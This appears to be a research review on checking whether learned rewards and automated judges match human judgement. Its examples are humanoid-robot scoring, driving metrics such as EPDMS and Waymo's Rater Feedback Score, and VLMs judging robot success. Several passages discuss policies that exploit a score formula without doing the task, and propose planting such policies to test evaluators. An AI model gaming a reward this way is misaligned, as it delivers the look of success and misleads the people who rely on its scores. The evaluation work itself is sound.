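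Unanimity can even lower confidence. *Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) models a police line-up in which each witness picks out a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one 13% of the time. The model includes a 1% chance that the line-up is faulty, for instance because the suspect looks conspicuous. In a faulty line-up, each witness picks the suspect 90% of the time, guilty or not. If guilt and innocence are equally likely initially, the probability of guilt rises to about 94% when three witnesses all pick the suspect, but is only about 59% when ten do. Ten witnesses would so rarely all pick even a guilty suspect in a fair line-up that a faulty one becomes a serious alternative explanation.

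Raters who nearly always recognise a good robot wouldn't cause such a fall, since a good robot should then get unanimous praise. But they still can't detect a fault that the camera angle hides. If half of all policies are good, and one in ten of the bad ones has such a fault, even a thousand approving raters can't raise the probability that a policy is good above 91%. A second camera angle could raise it further by showing the fault.

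### Why the verdicts don't reveal how accurate the yardsticks are

Researchers cannot work out how accurate the score and the raters are from their verdicts on one set of policies. Each policy passes both measures, only the score, only the raters, or neither. The shares of policies in these four groups add up to 100%, so only three of the shares are independent. But there are five unknowns: the share of policies that are good, the rate at which each measure fails good policies, and the rate at which each passes bad ones. Errors shared by the two measures would add more unknowns.

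In the opening example with independent errors, both yardsticks pass 34% of policies, both fail 34%, and each kind of disagreement accounts for 16%. At least three explanations fit these shares exactly:

| Explanation | Score is right | Raters are right | Chance that a policy both pass is good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 80% | 80% | 94% |
| The score is never wrong | 100% | 68% | 100% |
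| Errors with a correlation of 0.33 | 60% | 60% | 65% |

Researchers who treat the expert's score as the truth are choosing the second explanation without evidence. If the first is correct, they will also underrate the raters, who are right 80% of the time but will seem right only 68% of the time. Walter and Irwig warn that in medicine, too, it is easy to assume that a senior clinician's diagnosis is always correct.

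Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, found a way around the problem for medical tests. They apply both tests to two populations in which different shares of people have the disease. Each population supplies three free numbers, which makes six. There are also six unknowns, namely four error rates and two disease shares. In population $g$, the probability that both tests are positive is

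$$P_g(+,+) = \theta_g(1-\beta_1)(1-\beta_2) + (1-\theta_g)\,\alpha_1\alpha_2$$

Here $\theta_g$ is the share of people with the disease, $\beta$ is the rate at which a test misses it, and $\alpha$ is the rate of false alarms. Similar equations cover the other combinations of results. *Comparison of Two Rift Valley Fever Serological Tests in Cameroonian Cattle Populations* lists the three assumptions the method needs, for a study of blood tests: the share with the disease differs between the two populations, each test has the same error rates in both, and the tests' errors are independent given the true disease state.

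To see why a second population helps, suppose one set of policies is 80% good and another is 20% good. The score and the raters are again each right 80% of the time, with independent errors. Both pass 52% of the first set and 16% of the second. In each set, the score alone passes another 16%, and the raters alone pass another 16%. The assumption that the score is never wrong no longer fits these results, because the raters would have to pass 76% of the good policies in the first set but 50% in the second.

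The same numbers also fit one false solution, in which the labels "good" and "bad" are swapped and both measures are wrong 80% of the time. Researchers have to rule this out by assuming that at least one measure is better than chance.

Hui and Walter tried the method on two skin tests for tuberculosis, using data from a school district and a sanatorium. They estimated that the tests missed 3.4% and 3.1% of cases. The researchers who collected the sanatorium data had estimated 3.0% and 3.3% from 362 patients with tuberculosis confirmed by laboratory culture. The estimates are close, but both sets probably include some of the same patients.

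Robots are a harder case. *Online Performance Estimation with Unlabeled Data* (2024), which applies the method to machine-learning classifiers, suggests taking the two populations from different databases or splitting one dataset statistically. Policies from early and late in training, for example, would be easy to use as the two populations, but they would probably break the assumption of equal error rates. Bad policies from early in training mostly fall over, while later ones fail in subtler ways, so raters would probably pass more of the bad policies in the late set.

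Independence is even more doubtful. Hui and Walter consider it reasonable for tests with unrelated bases, such as an X-ray and a blood test. An expert and ten raters who all judge robots by eye against one clip are more like doctors reading the same X-ray. In the example with two sets, the verdicts would be the same if the yardsticks were right 75% of the time, their errors had a correlation of 0.15, and 86% of the policies in one set and 14% in the other were good. A policy in the weaker set that passed both yardsticks would then have a 52% chance of being good, instead of 80%.

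Statistical checks for shared errors are also unreliable. Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones (2024), in *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*, simulated four tests, two of which tended to miss the same patients. A model that assumed the tests' errors were independent typically put the share of cases those two tests detect 9 percentage points too high. The usual checks identified the right pair only 10% to 12% of the time and wrongly flagged the other two tests at least 49% of the time. A related method, which estimates each judge's reliability from the votes alone, lowered the accuracy of Kohli's nine models from 72.0% to 70.7%.

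Such models are still preferable to treating one measure as perfect. The simulations in *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models* support this even when the tests' errors are not independent. For robots, a more direct option is also to include some policies with faults that the researchers built in themselves.

### Agreeing for the right reason

Psychologists have long faced this problem because no measure of a trait such as anxiety is perfect. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) give the example of a test for rigid personality that researchers check against a psychiatrist's ratings, which may be no more valid than the test. If the two correlate, both reflect some common factor, but the correlation doesn't establish either as the standard. The same is true when an expert-tuned score agrees with human ratings.

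The score and the raters may agree because both track something other than the intended quality. Campbell and Fiske therefore ask for two kinds of evidence in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (1959). *Convergent validity* means that very different methods of measuring the same quality agree. For a running humanoid, a score computed from joint angles and ratings made from video should rank the robots' gaits in a similar order. *Discriminant validity* means that measures of different qualities don't agree too closely. For example, raters' marks for gait should not simply follow speed.

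The second kind of evidence matters because a rater's general impression can affect every rating they give. In a 1934 study that Campbell and Fiske reanalysed, classmates' ratings of children's courtesy and honesty correlated at 0.74. Their ratings of courtesy correlated at only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy.

Researchers can look for this by measuring two qualities in two ways. Here are some invented correlations for a set of running robots:

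| | Gait, by score | Speed, by simulator | Gait, by raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed, by simulator | 0.70 | | |
| Gait, by raters | 0.60 | 0.75 | |
| Speed, by raters | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.85 |

The raters' marks for gait correlate more strongly with the robot's speed in the simulator (0.75) than with the gait score (0.60). Both measures of gait may mostly reflect speed, so the correlation between them does not by itself show that either one measures gait well.

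Agreement also depends on what the judges know about each other's opinions. In one set of personality assessments, the staff's ratings agreed better with those of the subjects' teammates than with the subjects' ratings of themselves. Campbell and Fiske give several possible reasons, including that the staff had access to the teammates' ratings when making their own.

Agreement with fallible judges is still a sensible place to start. Cronbach and Meehl give the example of the thermometer, which people first trusted because it matched their sense of hot and cold. It then turned out to be more consistent than that sense and to fit better with other measurements, such as the pressure of a gas. A robot score could likewise prove better than its raters' judgment if it predicted things they hadn't seen, such as which robots would stay upright on a slope.

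### Reading the four outcomes

When researchers apply both yardsticks to a robot trained on a learned reward, each of the four possible results has an obvious reading and several rivals:

| Score | Raters | Obvious reading | Rival explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | The robot does what people wanted | Both yardsticks miss the same fault; someone selected the policy by its score or the clip by its looks; both mostly measure something else, such as speed |
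| High | Low | The robot exploits the formula | The formula covers something that viewers cannot see, such as energy use; the clip shows an unusually bad run; the raters judged style and the formula measures speed |
| Low | High | The formula is too narrow | The camera angle hides a fault that the formula penalises; the clip shows an unusually good run; the raters ignored part of the task |
| Low | Low | The learned reward is wrong | Training fell short; the robot's body cannot make the movement; the robot found a good solution that neither the expert nor the raters expected |

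Some rival explanations are easy to test. If the score is high and the ratings are low, the separate terms of the formula show where the points came from. A robot that earned nearly all of them for speed probably exploited the formula, while one that earned them for low energy use may have a merit that the video doesn't show. More rollouts will show whether a clip was typical. Finding out whether the reward caused a low result on both measures takes more work, because someone has to train the robot for longer or with another algorithm.

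A disagreement between the score and the raters shows that something needs explaining, but not which measure is at fault. Cronbach and Meehl add that the problem may be the idea behind both measures. Campbell and Fiske make a similar point about traits that turn out to be more than one thing. "Runs like the person in the video" could be such a case, because speed and gait can vary separately. The remedy would then be to measure speed and gait separately instead of arguing about which measure is right.

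When the score and the raters disagree, adjusting the formula until it matches the raters may well improve it, but the policies that prompted the change can't confirm the improvement. Cronbach and Meehl require fresh data for any new way of scoring a test, and for a robot score this means new policies.

### A design for one expert and ten raters

Mahesheka and colleagues had one expert-tuned score and ten participants, and a team with the same resources could learn considerably more from them. Suppose the team wants to compare two methods of learning a reward for the running humanoid. It could assemble 24 policies:

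- twelve trained on learned rewards, from six separate searches with each method
- two trained on the expert's score
- four deliberately poor ones
- three that earn a high score without running properly
- three that look right but have a fault that is hard to see

With six searches per method, the difference between the methods can be statistically significant even if their policies overlap a little in the ranking. With four, it can be significant only if every policy from one method ranks above every policy from the other. The table lists the main steps with rough cost estimates.

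| Step | Cost | Error it would expose |
|---|---|---|
| Choose rewards and checkpoints without using the expert's score | Lower reported results, because some of the best checkpoints go unused | A high score that came from selection |
| Let one person tune the score, a program pick the clips at random and outsiders rate them | Recruitment and payment of ten raters | Approval that depends on flattering clips or on a stake in the result |
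| Show the raters a second video of the runner, from another angle, that the expert never used | An hour or two of searching | A mistake that comes from the original clip |
| Write down the raters' question, the pass marks and the planned comparison before training | An afternoon, and less freedom to change course | Standards that shift to suit the results |
| Include the deliberately poor policies | Almost nothing, if the team saves early checkpoints | A yardstick that passes nearly everything |
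| Include policies that exploit the score | A few days' work for someone who has the formula | Bad ordering near the top of the scale |
| Include policies with hidden faults | A few more days | A shared error |
| Compare the two rankings over all 24 policies | About seven hours of the raters' time in total | Bad ordering anywhere in the set |

The poor policies should fail in different ways, because the comparison tests very little if they all make the robot fall over. Muslimani and colleagues got this variety by training agents partway on different rewards. In their small grid world, a ranking of 12 trajectories gave nearly the same assessment of a reward as a ranking of 1,200. A humanoid can fail in many more ways than an agent on a grid, so 24 policies may be too few.

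Twenty-four policies make 276 pairs. If three raters judge each pair, each of the ten raters judges about 83 pairs, which takes roughly 40 minutes at half a minute per pair. This is a modest workload, since a single expert reviewed 148 pairs in the lunar-lander study by Muslimani and colleagues. Training will usually take far more resources than rating. To evaluate one reward in that study, the researchers trained five agents, took five checkpoints from each and ran every checkpoint five times, for a total of 125 rollouts.

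The team should compute the score on the same rollouts that the raters watch. Otherwise, the score and the ratings could appear to disagree just because the robot stumbled in one rollout and not in another.

To compare the rankings, the team can use the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in its full form, which allows for ties:

$$\frac{P - Q}{\sqrt{(P + Q + X_0)(P + Q + Y_0)}}$$

$P$ and $Q$ are again the numbers of pairs that the score and the raters order the same way and opposite ways. $X_0$ is the number of pairs that tie only on the score, and $Y_0$ is the number that tie only with the raters. Suppose the raters see no difference in 30 of the 276 pairs, the score has no ties, and the score and the raters agree on 206 of the remaining pairs and disagree on 40. The coefficient is then 0.64.

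The coefficient depends strongly on which policies are included. Campbell and Fiske warn that correlations fall when the people in a sample are too alike, and a set of 24 similar robots would have the same effect. Easy cases raise the coefficient. Suppose ten robots fall over at once and ten others walk. The score and the ratings both put every walker above every faller, but their orders within each group are unrelated. The coefficient is still about 0.53, even though the two measures give no consistent indication of which walker is best. The team should therefore report a second coefficient for the twelve policies trained on learned rewards, since those are the ones it wants to compare.

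Three of the policies have hidden faults. One might drag a foot on the side away from the camera, and another might run well only by straining its motors. If both the score and the raters pass such a policy, the team has direct evidence of a shared error, which counting agreements could never provide. If at least one of them catches the fault each time, the result is less conclusive. With only three policies, both might still miss up to 63% of such faults, at 95% confidence, and the test covers only the kinds of fault built into these policies.

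## What has driving research found where scores and human raters disagree?

Research on self-driving cars has a published scoring formula that many teams share and human judgements of thousands of possible manoeuvres, both of which the robot studies mostly lack. When the formula and the people disagree, a reader can look up which term in the formula was responsible.

The formula is the *Extended Predictive Driver Model Score* (EPDMS), described by Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*. A driving program receives camera images from a real drive and plans the next four seconds. A simulator moves the car along that plan and scores the result. In the notation of *DriveWLA* (2026), the score is

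$$\text{NC} \times \text{DAC} \times \text{DDC} \times \text{TLC} \times \frac{5\,(\text{EP} + \text{TTC}) + 2\,(\text{LK} + \text{HC} + \text{EC})}{16}$$

Each of the four multipliers stands for a rule. The car must cause no collision (NC), stay on the drivable area (DAC), drive in the right direction (DDC) and obey traffic lights (TLC). A multiplier is 1 if the car keeps the rule and 0 if it breaks it, but NC and DDC can also be ½. The fraction is a weighted average of five qualities. Progress (EP) compares the distance covered with that of a rule-based planner that knows the exact position of everything around it. Time to collision (TTC) is 0 if the car comes too close to hitting something. Lane keeping (LK) is 0 if the car is more than half a metre from the centre of its lane for over two seconds. The two comfort terms depend on whether the plan continues the car's earlier motion smoothly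 (HC) and whether successive plans are consistent (EC).

Suppose a delivery van blocks part of the lane. One car moves over and passes it, and another slows down behind it:

| Term | Weight | Passes the van | Slows down behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four rules | multiplied | 1 | 1 |
| Progress | 5 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Time to collision | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Lane keeping | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Two comfort terms | 2 each | 1 | 1 |
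| EPDMS | | 13.5/16 = 0.84 | 14/16 = 0.88 |

Most drivers would pass the van, but the car that slows down scores higher. With these weights, leaving the lane raises the score only if it increases progress by more than 0.4.

Multiplying the rules prevents the most common fault that Knox and colleagues found in driving rewards, which is scoring a crash above staying parked. A parked car gets 11/16, or 0.69, and a car that crashes gets at most 0.5.

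Cao and colleagues tested the score on 83 driving programs and found a correlation of 0.89 with results from nuPlan, a simulator in which the car keeps replanning as the scene changes. This is good evidence that a test needing little computation can replace one needing much more. But nuPlan's results also come from a formula, and the comparison left out lane keeping, traffic lights and the consistency of successive plans, which nuPlan doesn't support. The comparison therefore doesn't test whether lane keeping has the right weight.

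### Waiving a rule that the human driver broke

Every scene comes from a real drive, so Cao and colleagues could also check what the human driver did there. They added a filter to each term $m$, which *DriveVLA-M0* (2026) writes as

$$\text{filter}_m = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } m(\text{human}) = 0 \\ m(\text{agent}) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

If the human driver also left the lane to pass the van, lane keeping counts as 1 for every car in that scene. The passing car then scores 15.5/16, or 0.97, and the car behind the van stays at 0.88, so the order reverses.

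The filter is used because the rules are sometimes wrong, and a recorded driver can be a better guide. Cao and colleagues justify it by pointing to mistakes in the map labels and to sensible manoeuvres such as briefly entering the opposite lane to get past an obstacle. They also acknowledge that human driving isn't always a reliable standard for safety, so the filter may hide real failures.

In *DriveCritic*, Song, Li and colleagues (2025) scored human drives, evidently without the filter, since it would have given every human drive full marks for lane keeping. On the test scenes, the drivers averaged 0.87 for lane keeping and 0.97 for traffic lights. Each scene is scored either 0 or 1 on each term, so the filter would switch off the lane rule in about 13% of scenes and the traffic-light rule in about 3%. In that 3%, a program that runs a red light loses no points for it, whether the human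 ran it too or the label was wrong.

The filter also acts only when the human gets exactly 0. A driver who slows down for a good reason and makes half the reference planner's progress gets 0.5, so the filter doesn't act. The filter's implementation affects results too. *DriveFuture* (2026) reports scores from before and after a correction to the filter under separate names, because they aren't comparable.

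### Where a person and the formula disagreed

Song and colleagues looked for scenes in which the formula seemed to score human drivers wrongly. They noticed that human drivers lost points mainly on lane keeping and progress, so they paired each human drive with an artificial alternative that differed on those terms. In some pairs, one car left its lane and made more progress while the other stayed in lane. In the rest, the human drove slowly, the alternative scored at least 0.2 higher on progress, and both got full marks on everything else.

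The main author of the study labelled all 1,166 test pairs, refined the guideline along the way and discarded pairs that were too ambiguous. Song and colleagues did not measure whether a second person would have agreed. The formula matched the author's choice in 41.4% of pairs. They don't split this figure by type of pair, but it can be worked out, because the formula must favour the faster car whenever only progress differs:

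| Type of pair | Pairs | Author chose the human drive | Formula matched the author |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lane keeping against progress | 663 | 608 (92%) | 284 (43%) |
| Progress only | 503 | 304 (60%) | 199 (40%) |
| All | 1,166 | 912 (78%) | 483 (41%) |

Song and colleagues chose the pairs because they expected the formula to fail on them, so its worse-than-chance result doesn't show how often it fails in ordinary traffic. The official version would also have done better. Where the human left the lane, the filter would have waived the penalty and ranked the human drive first, as with the van. The filter would have changed nothing in the progress-only pairs.

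The problem in those pairs is harder to fix. The formula always gives more points for more progress, but whether a driver should go faster depends on things it doesn't measure. The author preferred the slower human drive in 60% of these pairs and the faster alternative in 40%, so no fixed weight on progress, positive or negative, could have matched all the choices.

Song and colleagues then trained a vision-language model to make the choice from camera images, a map showing both paths, the car's current motion, and its scores for progress and lane keeping. The model's choice matched the author's in 76.0% of pairs, up from 48.0% before training. When they swapped the order of the two cars, its choice stayed the same 81.8% of the time.

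Always choosing the human drive would match the author's choice in 78% of pairs, slightly more than the model's 76%. The model isn't told which drive is human, but it may have learned to recognise one, since Song and colleagues had automatically labelled the human drive as the winner in 2,626 of their 4,564 training pairs. The test can't rule this out because every pair contains a human drive. Developers mostly need to compare two programs, and neither figure is much of a guide to how well the model would do that.

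### Three ratings per scene become a formula

Waymo, which runs a robotaxi service, asked people to rate possible manoeuvres. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes the resulting dataset of 4,021 short drives, chosen for rare situations such as a flock of birds on the road or a falling scooter. A formula like EPDMS is hard to apply in such scenes because it needs the exact position of every obstacle, and because swerving partly off the road may be the right thing to do.

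For each scene with ratings, a rater first finds the moment when the driver has to make a decision. A computer model proposes up to 64 ways to continue, and software narrows these to about a dozen varied candidates. The rater picks three, including at least one good one. Each starts with 10 points and can lose them on five dimensions:

- two points for a problem with safety, legality or reaction time
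- one point for unnecessary braking or poor efficiency

Even the raters' scores are partly a formula, because raters decide whether a fault occurred but Waymo set the basic deduction for each one. Under those deductions, a car that is unsafe but otherwise faultless gets 8 points, the same as one that brakes needlessly and drives too slowly. Raters can deduct more when several problems occur together.

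A new driving program will rarely follow any of the three rated paths exactly. The *Rater Feedback Score* therefore measures how close it comes to each of them after three and five seconds. Around each rated path is a zone in which the new path gets the full rating. For a car that starts at 11 metres per second (about 40 km/h) or more, the zone extends 1 metre to either side and 4 metres ahead and behind at three seconds, and 1.8 and 7.2 metres at five seconds. It shrinks to half that size at low speeds. Outside the zone, the rating $s$ falls off quickly:

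$$s \times 0.1^{\max\left(\frac{\Delta_{\text{lng}}}{\tau_{\text{lng}}},\, \frac{\Delta_{\text{lat}}}{\tau_{\text{lat}}}\right) - 1}$$

Here $\Delta$ is the distance from the rated path, lengthwise or sideways, and $\tau$ is the size of the zone in that direction. The formula takes the best result among the three paths at each time, averages the results for the two times, and raises any average below 4 to 4.

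Suppose raters gave 9 points to a swerve around a fallen box. A new program follows almost the same path for three seconds, so it scores 9 at that point. At five seconds it is 2.34 metres to the side, which is 1.3 times the limit, so it scores 9 × 0.1^0.3, or 4.5. If the other two rated paths are far away, the final score is 6.8.

The formula turns people's ratings of three paths into a fixed score for every possible path, which introduces errors that no rater made. If a path rated 10 passes a cyclist with 1.2 metres to spare, a path 0.9 metres closer leaves only 0.3 metres and can still score 10. A sensible manoeuvre that nobody proposed scores 4, the same as driving into a wall. Low ratings also have little effect, because the formula uses the best match and has a minimum of 4. A program that copies a path rated 2 scores no lower than one that resembles none of the three.

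Researchers had often measured the average distance between a program's path and the recorded drive. Xu and colleagues found only a loose relation between this distance and rater scores across 19 programs. WayNet was among the closest to the recorded drives but had a lower rater score than most, while HMVLM was further away than many and scored near the top. This could happen because several different manoeuvres are acceptable, but rater scores would also disagree with distance if they were a poor measure of driving.

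As further evidence, Xu and colleagues showed that the score rose from 7.14 to 7.39 as they gave a program relevant training data, more cameras and several attempts at each plan. These changes should improve driving, so the result is encouraging. A more direct test would compare the score with human ratings of the programs' own paths. They give individual examples where the score looks reasonable, but they don't report this comparison.

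### Programs trained on the scores

Several teams have since trained programs on these formulas. Rao, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Human Demonstration*, used PDMS, an older version of EPDMS that has no lane-keeping or traffic-light term. They bent and stretched each recorded human drive into thousands of variations, scored them all, and trained their program on the highest-scoring ones. In 55% of the 95,998 scenes with suitable variations, at least one variation scored higher than the human drive. Human drives that scored below 95 nearly always lost points in the weighted average only on progress.

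Their best program scored higher than the human drivers, whose results Kirby, Boulch and colleagues (2026), in *Driving on Registers*, list for the same test:

| Measure (out of 100) | Human drivers | Rao and colleagues' program |
|---|---|---|
| No at-fault collision | 100 | 99.3 |
| Stays on drivable area | 100 | 99.1 |
| Time to collision | 100 | 97.4 |
| Comfort | 99.9 | 100 |
| Progress | 87.5 | 93.4 |
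| PDMS | 94.8 | 95.6 |

The program's 0.8-point lead comes from progress. It caused a collision in at least 0.7% of scenes, or about 85 out of 12,146, while the humans caused none. This comparison is a little unfair to the program, because the other road users in the test repeat the movements they made around the human driver. Even so, the lead doesn't show that the program drives better than people. Rao and colleagues also reported the checkpoint that scored best on the test itself, which could account for part of the lead.

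Rao and colleagues also tried their programs in a different simulator, where each plan changes what the car sees next. The program in the table scored 46.7 there, almost the same as the best rival's 46.6. A version trained only on real scenes scored 44.0, against 39.4 for the best rival with a similar amount of training data. This simulator's score is also a formula, but a different one from the formula used in training.

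A total score can also rise while one of its parts gets much worse. When Rao and colleagues added simulated training scenes, a simpler version of their program rose from 50.8 to 56.1 on a harder test that uses EPDMS. On the computer-generated scenes in that test, its score for consistency between successive plans fell from 70.6 to 32.3. A passenger might well notice that change, but the consistency term has a weight of only 2 out of 16. Kirby and colleagues found that training their program to aim further ahead raised its PDMS from 90.0 to 90.6 but lowered its EPDMS from 39.4 to 37.8. The EPDMS test had only seven scenes, and the car started off course in some of them, so the different formula may not be the only reason the results disagree.

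Researchers have also trained driving programs on the Rater Feedback Score. According to Xu and colleagues, Poutine, a program trained on it, scored 7.986, while one trained on distance from the recorded drive scored 7.556. They attribute the difference to the choice of reward, although the two programs also had different training data. In *NORD*, Rawal, Gupta and colleagues (2026) reached 7.709 with only 450 examples for this stage of training.

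Seo and Joa (2026), in *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?*, started with a program that writes out its reasoning before it plans a path. They used 120 rated scenes to train a small controller that adjusts how strongly this reasoning affects the path. On 358 other scenes, the score rose from 8.236 to 8.303. They used those same scenes to pick the best version, which then scored 8.135 on Waymo's hidden test, ahead of the best published result of 8.079.

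The hidden test rules out that the controller had merely memorised the ratings, but it uses the same formula, with the same wide zones and the same minimum of 4. The gain of 0.067 points on the 358 scenes is also small. A minor fault lowers the score by one point, so the gain is equivalent to one fewer minor fault in about 15 scenes. New raters would have to watch the new paths to show whether people notice the difference.

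### What robot researchers can borrow

Song and colleagues' method of choosing pairs would suit a small study of robots. If a score for a running humanoid combines speed and leg movement, ten raters will reveal more about the score's weights by comparing a slow jog with a fast hop than by comparing a good run with a fall. The researchers should report those pairs separately from randomly chosen ones, because pairs chosen to find errors don't show how common errors are overall.

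Another useful check is to score the demonstration itself. If the person in the video would lose points for gait, the formula should be re-examined. This is easy for driving, because the human drove a car through the same scene and the recording contains the car's exact position. It is harder for an internet clip of a spider, which contains no joint angles and shows a body that differs from the robot's. Pose tracking, which Zeng and colleagues used for dogs and people, could supply some of the missing information but would introduce errors of its own.

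Nearly everyone accepts that a car should avoid collisions and stop at red lights, so people mostly argue about the other terms in a driving score. A score for moving like a spider may have no terms that are so widely accepted.

The Rater Feedback Score would need the most changes. It compares positions at fixed times, which makes sense for a car. But two humanoids could run in exactly the same way half a stride out of step, with opposite legs forward. A formula that compared their joints after three seconds would treat them as very different. Researchers would have to align the strides first, then decide how many degrees of difference at the knee still count as the same run. Waymo took its distance limits from an earlier driving dataset, but nobody has set limits for most robot movements.

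## Can a vision-language model stand in for the human raters?

A search over rewards produces more agents than people can watch. In the Gran Turismo study of Ma, Subramanian and colleagues, a VLM made ten comparisons per round to choose the best of five agents. The ten searches for one version of the system on one race track took 400 comparisons. Machine judges are fast and cheap. *RoboJev* (Chen, 2026) describes a model that decides in about a quarter of a second whether a robot arm completed its task, for 19 cents of processor time per thousand verdicts.

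A vision-language model's speed is only useful if its judgements resemble people's. Ma, Subramanian and colleagues assumed that current models can tell good behaviour from bad as well as people can, and then tested that assumption.

### Ten players and one model

They picked ten rounds of the search at random, which gave 100 pairs of agents. Ten people who knew the game each labelled 20 to 30 pairs blind, and at least two people judged every pair. The raters had the same written instruction as the search. The VLM, GPT-4.1, judged with three kinds of input. Telemetry here means the car's recorded states and actions.

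| Judge | Evidence | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| Another person | video | 78.5% |
| VLM | video and telemetry | 74.1% |
| VLM | telemetry | 71.5% |
| VLM | video | 63.0% |

Guessing would give 50%. The human raters had only the video, and when the VLM also had only the video, it did much worse than they did. Most of its success came from the telemetry. Adding video to the telemetry gained less than three points, which could be chance, because each rate would have a margin of error of five or six points even if all 200 to 300 labels were independent. The four-point gap between the VLM and the human raters could also be chance. The 11-point loss without telemetry is harder to explain by chance.

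A VLM that judges mostly from telemetry uses the same kind of data as an expert-tuned score, so it may miss the same faults. *Execution Logs Sway VLM Judges of Robot Progress* (Zhao and Yang, 2026) found that text shown with the frames can change a VLM's verdict on the same footage.

### Is 78.5% the most a judge could reach?

The VLM's agreement with people could in principle exceed the agreement between people, which Ma, Subramanian and colleagues suggest treating as an upper bound. Two people disagree whenever only one of them makes a mistake, so a judge who made no mistakes would agree with each of them more often than they agree with each other.

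Suppose every pair has a right answer, and each person finds it with probability $h$, independently of the others. Two people then agree with probability

$$h^2 + (1-h)^2$$

This equals 78.5% when $h$ is 88%, so a perfect judge would agree with people 88% of the time. A judge who is right with probability $v$ agrees with a person with probability

$$vh + (1-v)(1-h)$$

On these assumptions, the VLM was right about 82% of the time with both kinds of input and 67% of the time with video alone.

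The bound also fails if there is no right answer and people differ in taste. If 88% of people prefer the same agent in every pair, two of them agree 78.5% of the time, but a judge who always predicts the majority's choice agrees with 88% of them.

Human raters may also share mistakes, and a judge that avoids those mistakes can agree with them less. *SafeStage* (2026) compared automatic safety checks with human labels on 240 simulated rollouts. It treated the labels as a visual check instead of an error-free standard, because brief contacts and narrow clearances are hard to see in a video.

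Comparing judges with a majority vote causes a different problem, because it favors the people whose own votes helped decide the majority. In *$R^3$* (2026), three people and three VLMs graded 100 written answers from a model for robots. The VLMs matched the people's majority verdict on 90 to 93 answers, while individual people matched it on 94.7 on average. If the question had been yes or no, an equally reliable fourth person would have matched the majority on about 94 answers, so the best VLM was very close to human level on this task.

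### What one-sided errors do to a comparison

An agreement rate also doesn't show which way the judge errs. *OSCAR* (Wu and Gao, 2026) presents a system that generates a video of what a robot would do given a series of actions, so researchers can test a policy without a robot. GPT-5 judges from 32 frames of each video whether the robot completed its task.

Wu and Gao tested this judge on 100 real clips that people had already labelled, 50 as successes and 50 as failures. It matched the human label on 78. It correctly labelled 45 of the failures, a *specificity* of 0.90, but only 33 of the successes, a *recall* of 0.66. With only 50 successes in the test, the true recall could be from about 0.52 to 0.78.

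If a policy really succeeds at a rate of $p$, a judge with these error rates will on average report

$$0.66p + 0.10(1-p) = 0.10 + 0.56p$$

A policy that succeeds 80% of the time gets a reported success rate of 55%, and one that succeeds 50% of the time gets 38%. The ranking is correct, but the gap shrinks from 30 points to 17, and researchers would need nearly four times as many rollouts to detect it. Wu and Gao conclude that the judge under-reports success. By this formula, it does so only for policies that succeed more than 23% of the time. It over-reports success for worse policies, and one that never succeeds gets 10%.

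The judge's ranking of two policies is reliable only if its error rates are the same for both. Suppose policy A's gripper often blocks the view of the object, so the judge detects only 50% of A's successes, compared with 80% of policy B's. Suppose also that it mistakes 10% of each policy's failures for successes. If A succeeds 80% of the time and B 60%, their measured success rates will be 42% and 52%. Testing the judge on a mix of clips from many policies won't reveal this problem. Researchers would need to label some clips from each policy they want to compare.

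The check also used real videos, while the judge was used to assess generated ones. Across seven policies, its estimated success rates correlated at 0.85 with the real rates and differed from them by only 1.7 percentage points on average. A judge with the measured error rates would come that close only if most of the policies succeeded on roughly 19% to 27% of tasks, or if flaws in the generated videos happened to cancel out its errors. If the flaws did cancel out the errors, a better judge could make the estimates worse.

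### Newer judges and harder clips

Other judges may err in the opposite direction. In *FailBench*, Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan (2026) tested 13 models on 2,197 attempts from 14 public sources. They measured *balanced accuracy*, the average of a judge's accuracy on successes and on failures, which is 0.50 for guessing. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, reached 0.77, about the same as GPT-5 in the check by Wu and Gao (0.78). Navasardyan and colleagues also read the reasoning of another strong model, Gemma 4, and had the impression that it tended to settle doubtful cases as successes, though they read only a small share of the errors. In one video, an apple fell before it reached a bowl, but the model described it as clearly visible inside the bowl. A correction worked out for one judge may therefore not suit another.

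The models did well when success meant that an object had visibly moved, but little better than chance when success depended on contact, such as whether a peg was fully in its hole. No model exceeded 0.60 on such assembly tasks.

Balanced accuracy also makes it easier to spot judges that have learned very little. RoboFAC-7B is a model trained to detect robot failures. Its developers reported an accuracy of 80.6%, but 79.7% of their test clips were failures. On a balanced set of 60 clips from the same source, the model labeled 58 as failures. Song and colleagues' driving judge had a similar weakness, since always choosing the human drive would have matched its accuracy.

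The most recent models do considerably better on some of this material. Chen reports 93.3% on 268 recordings of low-cost robot arms for GPT-6 Astra, which saw only four frames per attempt. Navasardyan and colleagues' best result on recordings from the same collection was 78%. The two studies used different clips, but that is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

Chen's own model, which was trained on recordings of these arms, scored 95.2% on them but only 78.2% on 459 attempts from laboratories and robots that were new to it. The general model it was built from scored 79.4% on those attempts, so the extra training helped only on familiar robots.

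In another of Chen's tests, one person labelled 200 clips from public datasets and could not decide on 65 of them. The leading models were right on 93% to 94% of the other 135, but these figures exclude the clips in which success was hardest to judge. A judge that has to answer yes or no will count each of those clips as a success or a failure, which could determine which of two similar policies scores higher.

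All of these tests are about whether a robot completed a task, and Navasardyan and colleagues included no humanoids. The tests are therefore weak evidence that a VLM can judge whether a humanoid runs like the person in a video. The Gran Turismo comparison is more relevant because it was about which agent drove better.

### Does an accurate judge train a good robot?

Some learned rewards, known as *progress reward models*, are themselves VLMs that estimate how far a robot has got with its task. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark for such models, with scores from 1 (no progress) to 5 (a perfect result).

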